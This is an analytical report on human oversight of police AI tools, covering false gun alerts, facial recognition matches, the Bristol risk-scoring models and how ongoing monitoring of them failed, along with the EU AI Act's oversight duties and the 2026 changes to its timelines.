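Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that the software sent the alert at 7.04 pm and that, by 7.06, two school safety managers and a school safety official from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7.23. Police drew their guns on Allen, who had no weapon.

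The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, which stopped any further action through the software, but people who had already received the alert could still act on it. It had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a report by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the video on a phone and enlarged it, which made the text message announcing the cancellation easy to miss, and noticed the message only after the police had cleared the grounds.

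The school system says that other staff receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". It is a lot to expect a principal who has just seen what looks like a gun near a pupil to wait for the review. The principal would have had good reason to do so, because fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the software had produced since 2023 had required a call to the police. It is unclear whether the principal knew this. Investigators were told that principals had received training but could not confirm it because nobody produced attendance records.

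The officers also had too little information. They were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", in the school system's words. An officer who hears only that will assume that someone saw a gun. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of officers doubting the alert after they had confronted Allen.

One remedy would be to send alerts only to the reviewers until they have decided. This would delay the alert to everyone else by up to two minutes when the gun is real, which is a long time in a school shooting. A better compromise might be to send the alert to everyone, mark it as unreviewed, and replace the picture with a clear notice if the reviewers cancel it. The police dispatcher could also call the reviewers while officers are on their way. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, which left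 enough time for such a call.

The school system mainly chose more training and reminders. The inspector general also recommended that staff all view alerts in the same app and that the school system reconsider how many people receive them. These two changes seem more promising because they do not rely on a frightened principal remembering the protocol. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched another county school because of an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

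### From a match to an arrest

The two cases suggest a procedure for an officer who has a picture of a robber and wants to search stored photographs.

1. **Form a view first.** Before searching, she writes down what the picture shows, including any scars or unusual features, and whether it is good enough to use. Judging first does not reliably protect the final decision, as the experiments with criminal cases showed, but it gives a colleague something to compare with the software's answer.
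2. **See the output with its error rate.** The useful figure is how often past leads from similar pictures turned out to be right. Suppose 40 of every 100 robbers have a photograph in the database, and the software ranks the right man first 90% of the time when he is there. If it always returns its best candidate, only 36 of 100 leads will be right, although a supplier could truthfully advertise 90%.
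3. **Look for evidence that does not derive from the match.** This includes evidence that he is innocent. A call to Williams's employer might have ended the case.
4. **Record reasons.** She does this whether she accepts or rejects the match, so that rejecting it is no more work. Anyone who has to approve an arrest should see these reasons and the original picture, not just her summary.
5. **Act or decline.** The more harm an action could do, the more evidence she needs. If she declines, she tells everyone who received the match, and if she has already made an arrest, someone on duty must be able to release the man at any hour.

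This would take far longer than approving a match, perhaps several days for some cases. A force that cannot spare the time should run fewer searches.

### Seconds on the street, weeks at a desk

Live facial recognition does not allow time for all of this. The officer cannot form a view before the alert, and the person it flags may be out of sight within half a minute. Detroit avoids the problem by banning live and mobile facial recognition.

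A force that does use live facial recognition can brief officers before the shift on its error rate, what they may do after an alert, and what they need before going further. After an alert, an officer has seconds to decide whether to speak to a man but minutes to decide whether to arrest him. That gives her time to ask his name, look at a document and check the details of the person on the watchlist. Shaun Thompson's passport photograph was independent evidence of this kind, and the officers had no independent evidence against him when they threatened to arrest him.

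Several officers surrounding a man in a busy street to talk to him can frighten and embarrass him, even if they let him go after two minutes, and this happens before anyone has evidence besides the match. With a stored image, the police can often rule a man out without his knowing that they suspected him.

A mistaken match from a stored-image search can go unnoticed for longer than one that leads to a street stop, where the person is there to answer and the mistake may come to light quickly. A detective can spend weeks collecting evidence that seems to fit, and may not hear the suspect's side until the suspect is in custody. Before asking for a warrant, the detective should therefore have to record what they did to find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

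## Oversight after a tool is in service

A tool can pass every test before launch and become unreliable later, while officers keep using it as they were trained to. An officer who reviews outputs one at a time may notice that some look odd, but she can rarely tell why or whether colleagues elsewhere see the same thing. Someone therefore has to review outputs from many officers together over a period of months.

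### Children who dropped off the list in Bristol

Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database in 2016, and it now holds records on nearly half a million people. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, describe what happened to two models that used the database, one to score children's risk of sexual exploitation and the other their risk of criminal exploitation. Both used information from several public agencies, including signs of trouble outside police records, such as persistent school absence or family rent arrears.

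The police then wanted to score children across all five council areas in the region. Talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled, so the force stopped using Bristol's data and relied on its own. Police records covered victims and perpetrators of crime but not wider social information. The software would have had almost no data on a child whose only warning signs were missed lessons and unpaid rent.

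Council staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results, and one wrote that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. Another had worked through the 30 names on the list, emailing people and checking details, but gave up because it took so long. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models, which staff had described as "not fit for operational use".

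People caught the failure but left almost no record of it. Social Finance, a non-profit that reviewed the project for the council, could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police seem to have recorded why they stopped using the models. Gary Davies, who led the joint team, told the reporters that staff never relied on the scores. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports that social workers used them to prioritise children for support, and that safeguarding leads in schools could see them in an app. Without records, nobody can establish how much the scores mattered or trace the children whom the models scored too low.

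### Faults that appear only across many cases

Drift is a loss of accuracy over time as the data or the world changes. In Bristol the data changed suddenly because of a decision by the police. Drift can also happen when the same records no longer indicate the same level of risk. If gangs start recruiting children with good attendance and no police record, a model built on older cases will give those children low scores even though every entry about them is correct.

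Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups. Avon and Somerset Police had a "bias check app" that compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas, the firm that audited VioGén, reviewed the force's data for the reporters and objected that comparing averages does not test for discriminatory outcomes. For example, a model could give two groups the same average score and flag 100 people in each, but be wrong about 20 of those flagged in one group and 60 in the other.

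A supplier's update can suddenly change how a tool performs. If a new version of face matching software scores every pair slightly higher, the same threshold of 0.64 will produce more false alerts. The officer reviewing them may notice the extra work without realising that the software has changed.

New uses tend to arrive more gradually. Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff about the Avon and Somerset programme, found that systems had taken in more data and spread beyond their original purposes. Earlier test results may not apply to the new use. For example, a score good enough to prompt a call from a family worker may be much too weak to help detectives choose suspects.

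An update to one tool can also cause problems in other tools that use its output. If new transcription software more often drops the word "not", risk scores based on the transcripts may rise, but the team that runs the scoring tool will find nothing wrong with its own software. The PROBabLE Futures researchers want new studies of such chains of tools. In the meantime, a force can list which tools feed which, and retest the whole chain when any part of it changes.

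### A product manager and a reason to act

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) advises forces to appoint a product manager for each tool in routine use. The manager watches for drift, tracks the weaknesses that earlier tests exposed and makes sure the remedies still work. The force should also set limits in advance and, if the tool breaches one, have it reviewed, retested and retrained, and send it back to the ethics committee. Even without a breach, the force should retest the tool at regular intervals that depend on the risk. It should also watch for supplier upgrades and have a way to escalate complaints from staff and the public.

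A product manager in Bristol would have had an obvious reason to retest the models when the council's data disappeared. For slower changes, whether a manager sees a reason to retest depends largely on which measure the force monitors, and the College lets each force choose.

Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models*, a 2025 response to a records request, reports an accuracy of 99.2% for a model that predicts reoffending. The model's precision, the share of flagged people who did reoffend, was 76%, and its recall, the share of reoffenders it flagged, was 34%. If all three figures come from the same test, about 1% of the people in it reoffended, or roughly 1,000 in every 100,000.

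| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 331 | 645 |
| Did not reoffend | 107 | 98,917 |

The model missed almost two-thirds of the reoffenders, which the accuracy figure does not show. If the model stopped flagging anyone, its accuracy would still be 99.0%, so a force that investigated only when accuracy fell below 99% would not detect the failure.

The force also published a fourth measure, a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.71. This coefficient summarises all four cells of such a table in one number, with a maximum of 1. It cannot exceed the square root of precision times recall, which is 0.51 here, so the force must have used different data or a different threshold for it, or made a mistake. The counts of correct and incorrect flags would show which. The applicant had asked for audit data of that kind, and the force replied that it recorded only the model scores.

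Collecting figures is also of little use if nobody acts on them. A burglary model had precision below 10% for more than three years, according to data Eticas reviewed. The force told the reporters that it never deployed this model, and that an automated audit had kept running on an old file. That may well be true, but this explanation suggests that people were not reading the audits very closely.

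The ethics committee advised caution in 2016 and does not appear to have discussed predictive analytics after 2017. The force says on its website that a dedicated ethics group reviews every data science project, yet that group has never met. A spokesperson explained that no model had raised potential ethical issues. But the group is supposed to find such issues, which it cannot do if it meets only after the force has found one. A tool should therefore return to the committee automatically if it breaches a preset limit.

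The College also asks forces to plan for switching a tool off and to work out how that would affect other systems. Staff who rely on software to rank crime reports, for example, will need another way to choose which to read. The plan should cover past outputs too. In Bristol, someone could have saved the code, written down the reasons for stopping, told schools to disregard the old scores and looked again at the children who had dropped off the list.

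### Two units that override 5% of outputs

A force has to monitor its reviewers as well as its software. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that officers reject. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 60 are wrong, and each unit overrides 50.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 | 3 |
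| Correct outputs overridden | 5 | 47 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 15 | 57 |
| Mistakes left after review | 20 | 104 |

Unit B would have caught about as many errors by overriding 50 outputs at random. It also ends up with more mistakes than the 60 it would have had with no review. A manager who saw only the override rates would think the two units equally good.

In practice the force does not know which 60 outputs are wrong. The easiest way to distinguish the units is to have an experienced colleague re-examine the overridden outputs, mixed with accepted ones so that she cannot guess what the first officer decided. If her judgement is sound, she will agree with about 45 of Unit A's overrides and three of Unit B's. A random sample of 100 accepted outputs would reveal less, since it would contain one or two errors from Unit A and about six from Unit B, and chance could hide much of that difference.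 The force still needs this sample because most of Unit B's uncaught errors are among the outputs it accepted. It should also sample cases that scored too low for anyone to see.

Another method is to plant errors. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. If a force gave each unit 40 outputs it knew to be wrong, Unit A would catch about 30 and Unit B about two. The planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones, and the force should spread them over several months because people find errors more easily when they are more common. It also has to intercept any planted error that an officer accepts before anyone acts on it. That is feasible for searches of stored photographs or for interview summaries, but risky for live alerts.

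The force can also compare overrides with what happened later. If people whose risk flags were rejected go on to offend as often as people whose flags were accepted, the officers' judgement has probably added little. Accepting a flag may distort this comparison, because it may lead to visits that prevent an offence or to closer attention that uncovers one. The comparison works better for face matches, because later evidence may establish who was in the picture, and the officer's decision cannot change who it was.

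In *Beyond Responsible AI*, Bland asks that every evaluation report how human judgement interacted with the system and whether the system changed during the evaluation. He also distinguishes between whether a tool works and whether it helps. Davies recalled that most of the children with the highest scores in Bristol were already known to social workers. If so, even a correct, carefully reviewed score would often have changed nothing.

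### Courts, complaints and inspectors

Courts and complaints bodies can ask questions that a force would not ask itself, but someone usually has to bring them a case, and that person has to know that software was involved. John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, asked Avon and Somerset Police in early 2024 how they were using his data. The force refused to say, but months later, after he had hired solicitors, it confirmed that he was on its Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. It has since told him that he has no risk score because nothing had linked him to an offence in the previous two years. In July 2025 his lawyers gave notice of a legal challenge. The force has said it is looking for an independent party to review its models, but has not said that his case is the reason.

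Disclosure to the defence lets a court examine a tool without a separate lawsuit, but it helps only defendants. A child whom a model overlooked has no trial in which to challenge it and no reason to complain about software she has never heard of. Complaints can still reveal a wider fault if the force records which tool and version each one involved. Otherwise, ten complaints about ten officers may look unrelated even if the same update caused them all.

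The police inspectorate for England and Wales can examine forces without waiting for a complaint. It can compare them and publish recommendations, but it cannot order a chief constable to withdraw a tool. Statewatch reports that the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, has criticised forces for acquiring technology "without fully understanding the capabilities". Reoffending scores and AI-drafted witness statements largely fall outside his remit.

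Outside review also achieves less when nobody publishes it. In 2021 officials from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation examined the Bristol project and warned that "legality is not the same as legitimacy". The public learned of the review only through the reporters' records request, after the council had dropped the exploitation models.

### The PoliceAI register

A public register would at least let people see which tools exist. The government has promised one through PoliceAI, a national centre that formally opened on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years. The NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* (2026) gave autumn as the expected date for a first version. PoliceAI did not appear to have published it by early December.

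According to the government's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the register will explain what each tool does, why the police use it, what risks they have identified and how they reduce them. The rules on what forces must disclose were still under discussion in June, but the government expected them to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch points out that forces could then withhold details to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security.

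The register could still be informative despite those exemptions. Avon and Somerset Police released more than 36,000 model performance scores in response to records requests under the same law, far more detail than the register is due to contain. How much the register discloses will depend largely on how readily forces claim commercial confidentiality on behalf of their suppliers.

Completing the register does not seem to be compulsory. The government "expects" all chief constables to do it and says it "will act" if they do not, but it does not specify how. It could withhold grants, though Bland notes that forces buy most of their AI locally, without central funding, so withholding them would affect only some of the AI that forces buy.

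The PROBabLE Futures team wants transparency to be mandatory. Its report makes 26 recommendations to the Home Office, PoliceAI, prosecutors, judges and technology companies, among others. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) lists several, including public registries, better training and independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition.

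Bland is concerned that a register can record how a force governs a tool without recording whether the tool achieved anything. He wants it to include evaluation findings, even negative or inconclusive ones. An entry for the Bristol models could have accurately listed their purpose, risks and safeguards without mentioning that the council's data was no longer available. To be useful for oversight, an entry also needs the current version, the date and results of the last test, and a note of any withdrawal.

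### A national standards body or local control

JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* (2025) summarises the law reform organisation's case for an independent central body that would set mandatory technical and governance standards in statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic work. The body would also help forces test their tools against these standards and include a citizens' panel. JUSTICE argues that commercial companies will otherwise set the standards, and gives the example of a gunshot detection tool with a claimed accuracy of 97% that an independent review put at 14%. The two figures may measure different things, and a chief constable comparing products would also struggle to tell whether they do. The body would be useful even if it only defined "accuracy" and required suppliers to report precision and recall as well.

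PoliceAI will do some of this work, since it has a laboratory to test tools for forces. But it also has to speed up adoption, so it is badly placed to be the only judge of those tools, and it will not rule on whether using one is ethical. Its director answers to the board and chief executive of the College of Policing. The chief executive, Andy Marsh, has said that the College should test tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire through policing". In 2019, as chief constable of Avon and Somerset, he announced that predictive analytics would drive every part of the force within a year. Alex Murray, now PoliceAI's interim director, supported JUSTICE's call for a central body when he led the police chiefs' work on AI.

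The Home Office says in a written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), that buying and adopting technology are operational matters for chief constables, who know their local priorities. Chief constables also answer to elected police and crime commissioners, although the government plans to abolish those posts. Other arguments for local control are practical. A mistake in a national standard could affect all 43 forces at once, and an approved setting that suits a crowded London street may not suit a market town. In Bristol, local staff who knew the children noticed that the scores had gone wrong.

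But those staff had no access to the code and could not require a retest, and the force's own ethics group never met. A national body could hear staff's doubts, set minimum tests and stop the use of any tool that failed them. Chief constables would still decide whether to use a tool that passed. They would lose the freedom to use one that nobody had tested properly, but local knowledge is a weak reason for keeping that freedom.

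JUSTICE's summary concentrates on setting standards and helping forces meet them, while the civil liberties group Liberty puts more weight on enforcement. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for a regulator to enforce continuous monitoring, a traceable record of every AI-assisted decision, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. On 25 November 2026, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology that will consider what safeguards are necessary. The committee is accepting evidence until 3 February 2027, according to UK Parliament's *Technology in policing*.

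## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union has already legislated for some of what JUSTICE and Liberty want in England and Wales. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI in sensitive uses and lets national authorities take non-compliant systems out of service. The Act binds police in Spain and Germany but not in Britain. Its main rules for police systems apply only from 2 December 2027, so courts have not yet applied them.

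The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A police force that buys face matching software is a deployer, while Spain's Interior Ministry is probably the provider of VioGén, which it runs. Brandner and Louban (2024) point out in *Human(s) in the loop(s)* that German police, some of whom hope to develop their own AI, can be both at once.

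### Which police systems are high-risk

A police system is normally high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Point 1 covers biometrics. It includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing faces or other traits with a database. It also includes software that infers emotions or sensitive characteristics from biometric data.

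Point 6 covers law enforcement and has five entries:

- estimating someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- lie detectors and similar tools;
- evaluating how reliable evidence is;
- estimating the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

The Act bans some predictions of offending outright, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview dates that ban to February 2025. The table applies the list to the kinds of tools police already use.

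| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition, or a search of stored photographs for an unknown face | Yes | Remote biometric identification (point 1) |
| Software that only confirms a man is the person on his passport | No | Point 1 excludes checks of a claimed identity |
| A reoffending score | Yes | Risk of offending (point 6) |
| VioGén's score | Yes, if the formula counts as AI | Risk of becoming a victim (point 6) |
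| Software that prioritises emergency calls | Yes | Emergency services (point 5) |
| A ranking of crime reports | Probably not, unless it scores people | Not on the list |
| A drafted witness statement or interview summary | Probably not, unless it evaluates the evidence | Not on the list |

It is uncertain whether VioGén counts as AI under the Act, which defines AI as software that infers from its input how to generate an output. A fixed formula that people wrote by hand might not qualify, but a formula that a program fitted to past cases is more likely to qualify.

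The provider of a listed system can conclude that the system is not high-risk, for example because it does only preparatory work. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that a 2026 amendment simplified what the provider has to register. Providers cannot use this exemption for a system that profiles people, so most risk-scoring systems will remain high-risk.

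The last two rows of the table matter more. If software ranks a burglary report 640th and nobody opens it, the Act's oversight rules probably don't protect the victim. They probably also don't protect a man whose AI-drafted statement describes a thief he never saw.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14 is the Act's main rule on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which the 2026 amendments did not change. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use".

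The duty in Article 14 concerns what the software makes possible, so an officer who approves every match without reading it does not breach that article, though her force may be breaching Article 26, which covers deployers. Article 14 also covers only one stage of a system's life, and other articles deal with risk management, the decision to deploy and later monitoring. The preamble is broader. Under *Recital 73*, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, people should also be able to ensure that a system's impacts "are addressed over the system's lifecycle".

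Under the second paragraph of Article 14, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore the last in a series of safeguards. The paragraph covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* includes misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams despite a warning on the match report, and a provider that knows this can happen would struggle to argue that a warning is enough.

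Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the software where technically feasible, identify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. With face matching, for instance, the provider could make the software display the similarity score next to both photographs and leave the length of reviewers' shifts to the police force.

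This choice gives providers a reason to prefer instructions, which take much less work to write than software. A provider might put "a trained officer should check each match carefully" in the manual and leave the force to find the officer, the time and the training. Whether that is adequate depends on how strictly regulators read the requirement that measures be "commensurate with the risks". Under a strict reading, the provider would be expected to build in whatever it reasonably can, because a busy force can ignore a manual more easily than a screen that requires a second reviewer before continuing.

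### Five things the overseer must be able to do

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column of the table applies each ability to an officer who reviews face matches.

| Ability | What it could mean for her |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows how often it is wrong about blurred images and can see that false matches doubled this week |
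| Remain aware of automation bias | The software reminds her that it can be wrong, or shows her how she did on known errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a similarity score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that two photographs show the same man |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject a match and remove it from the case file |
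| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the search or switch off the cameras |

The EU AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name, but it requires only awareness of it. A provider could comply by adding a sentence to a training slide. This could have little effect on what officers do, since people in the face-matching experiments followed wrong answers even when they knew how often the system erred.

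VioGén could have difficulty meeting the Act's override requirement, because Spanish officers can only raise its scores and so cannot fully disregard or reverse one they think is too high. The Interior Ministry could argue that a one-way override is "appropriate and proportionate" because it errs towards protecting women. That reading seems reasonable, but the text of the Act does not settle whether it is correct.

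A stop button can turn off a camera system, but it cannot recall alerts that people have already received, as at Kenwood High School. A "safe state" should arguably include a cancellation notice to everyone who received an alert.

### Two people for each identification

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

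"No action" covers street stops as well as arrests. In London, one engagement officer judges a live match before approaching someone. A force in Madrid that used this procedure would need a second person to confirm the match before the approach, unless the exception applied. The competence requirement would exclude someone like the Detroit timekeeping sergeant who signed the warrant request for Williams.

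The Act does not define "separately". Under Recital 73, the two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the system's operator. The recital also says that automatic entries in the system's log could be a sufficient record, and that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. Still, "verified" implies that each person examines the evidence, and "separately" implies that each reaches a conclusion without relying on the other's. Two clicks alone therefore seem insufficient, though a force might read the recital as allowing them.

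The Act does not expressly prevent the second reviewer from seeing the first reviewer's answer. This is a weakness because a "same person" label swayed the Maryland volunteers even when they thought it came from a human. If the software shows the second officer that a colleague has already confirmed the match, she sees two such labels instead of one.

Reviewers who never confer will still make some of the same mistakes. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly accepts 25 of them, as the Maryland volunteers did. If their errors were unrelated, two reviewers would both accept only about six of the same matches, so the second would remove about three-quarters of the errors left by the first. But suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of 80 easy pairs and 85% of 20 close lookalikes. Each still accepts 25, but both now accept about 15 of the same matches, so the second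 reviewer removes only about two-fifths of the errors left by the first. Most of the remaining errors are lookalikes, such as Shaun Thompson and his brother.

The rule also means that police will miss some wanted people because one of the two officers was unsure. Volunteers who saw the "same person" label recognised 72% of true matches. If two people with that success rate both had to agree, and their errors were unrelated, they would confirm about 52%. Trained reviewers should do better, and the figure would also be higher if both reviewers tended to miss the same matches.

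### When the law can remove the second check

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". A police force cannot exempt itself, but the Act gives legislators no criteria for deciding what is disproportionate, so a national parliament could try to exempt all police use in a single provision. The rule would then mainly bind users without powers of arrest, such as stadium operators.

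It is unclear whether any member state has passed such a law. None has needed one yet, because the two-person rule does not apply until December 2027.

The exception exists for practical reasons, since a man on a watchlist for stabbings may be out of sight in 30 seconds, and a small station may have only one trained reviewer on duty at night. Neither reason applies to a search of stored photographs after a shop theft, because the police usually have days to check a match. The second reviewer could also work remotely for several stations, since Recital 73 allows the reviewers to belong to different organisations.

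A national law could instead let one trained officer decide to speak to someone, but require a second to confirm the match before an arrest. This would preserve the quick response and keep the second check for the step that does the most harm. Even a complete exemption would not allow an arrest based solely on the software's output, because the Law Enforcement Directive and other parts of the AI Act still restrict such decisions.

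### Duties before, during and after use

Article 14 deals with designing systems so that people can oversee them during use, so oversight across the whole lifecycle also depends on the articles around it. The table shows the main ones.

| Stage | Provider | Police force |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Manage risks (Article 9), enable logs (12), enable oversight (14) | None, unless it builds the system |
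| Before first use | Show that the system complies (43) | Assess effects on fundamental rights (27) |
| Use | Supply instructions (13) | Follow them, assign overseers and check input data (26) |
| Monitoring | Collect performance data (72), report serious incidents (73) | Watch the system, keep logs and pass on problems (26) |
| Stopping | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a faulty system (20) | Suspend use if there is a serious risk (26) |

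Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and then add controls, information and training for those that remain. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. The provider has to consider the knowledge and training it can expect a deployer to have when choosing safeguards, so one that sells to small rural forces should not assume that each employs a statistician.

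Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A supervisor could use this to find out who confirmed a wrongful match. The log does not have to include how long the reviewers looked or what they saw, so it could show that two people approved 500 matches in an afternoon without showing whether they compared any faces. It also does not have to include input that produced no match, so a log that records only the minimum cannot show whom the system missed.

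### What the force has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A police force that deploys a system must take measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions for use. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". If the instructions specify how officers should review a match, ignoring them can put the force in breach.

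These words would address several of the failures in the Williams case, including the detective's alleged lack of training and the investigators' lack of authority to release him. "Support" is vaguer, but it should at least include enough time. An officer with 2.4 minutes to read a 3,000-word file lacks adequate support, even if she is certified.

The 2026 amendments weakened a separate duty in Article 4, which covers staff who work with any AI system. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin points out that Article 26's more specific duty on high-risk systems remains. An officer who reviews face matches must therefore still have the necessary training, while a colleague who uses a chatbot for letters may need much less.

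A police force that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Had the Act applied in Bristol, this duty would have mattered once the police models stopped using the council's data. It also bears on image quality, since searching for a thief with a dark still that shows half his face is hard to reconcile with the duty.

The force must monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. The suspension does not require an outside order, but it depends on the force suspecting a risk, and a force that never tests its reviewers may miss the evidence of one.

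It must also keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short. Williams was arrested ten months after the match, so a log kept for the minimum period would have been gone before he knew he needed it. A police force should keep the log at least until the case and any appeal are over.

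### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before a police force first uses a high-risk system, Article 27 requires it to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe:

- how, for how long and how often the force will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
- how the force will carry out human oversight;
- what the force will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

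The force sends the results to the supervising authority and updates the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

The 2026 amendments let a force refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where it overlaps with the fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will produce a questionnaire for this purpose. Reusing the material avoids duplicate work, but data protection assessments focus on how an organisation handles information and may not consider whether one trained reviewer can cover a night shift.

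Article 27 requires a police force to describe in writing how its oversight will work, and a supervisor can compare that description with what the force does in practice. It does not require the force to test that oversight, consult the public or reject a system that scores badly. A force could complete the assessment by stating that its reviewers will have only ten seconds for each match, although it might then be breaching Article 26.

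The public will see little of this because police register their high-risk systems in a restricted part of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can consult.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after sale. The police forces that use the system hold much of the useful information. If 30 forces each see a few more false matches after an update, the provider may be the only one able to recognise a common fault.

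Articles 26 and 72 do not require police to share sensitive operational data, meaning police information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A force can reasonably withhold the name of a suspect under surveillance. It would have a much weaker reason to withhold the number of false matches in a given month, but a cautious force might still claim the exclusion applies.

The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. Under the amended Article 72, it will issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin. Providers will have more freedom to adapt their plans, but supervisors may find the plans harder to compare.

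Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest after a false match could qualify. The provider will often not know about the arrest, so Article 26 requires the police force to inform the provider immediately.

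An alert that officers correctly reject will rarely qualify as a serious incident, so only routine monitoring under Article 72 would reveal a bias in false alerts, and only if someone counted them.

### The new dates, and systems already in service

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including police systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

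The postponement does not explicitly cover the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. However, these articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk also start in December 2027, so in practice police systems become subject to all these duties at the same time.

Many existing systems will have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, two years and eight months after the rules begin for new systems.

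The grace period applies to a type and model, not to each copy. A supplier that sells face matching software to one Belgian force in November 2027 could sell the same software, unchanged, to 20 more forces in 2028 and 2029, and none of them would have to comply before August 2030. This gives suppliers a reason to bring products to market before the deadline.

The rule may also discourage improvements. Changing an alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 is probably not a significant change of design, but replacing the matching algorithm probably is. A force might therefore keep an older, less accurate version to avoid the new duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the trigger as substantial modification, a term that the Act defines elsewhere. Article 111 instead refers to "significant changes in their designs", and courts may have to decide whether the two mean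 the same thing.

If VioGén's formula counts as AI and Spain's next government introduces the new risk indicators before December 2027, the Act may not apply to the system until 2030. If the government introduces them later and they change the design significantly, the full requirements would apply immediately.

Police and border guards share information through the EU's own large databases. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, AI components of these databases that were in service before 2 August 2027 have a separate compliance deadline of 31 December 2030. None of these extensions suspends the Act's bans.

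### Technical standards still in draft

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A good standard on human oversight could therefore define "effectively" in far more detail than Article 14 does.

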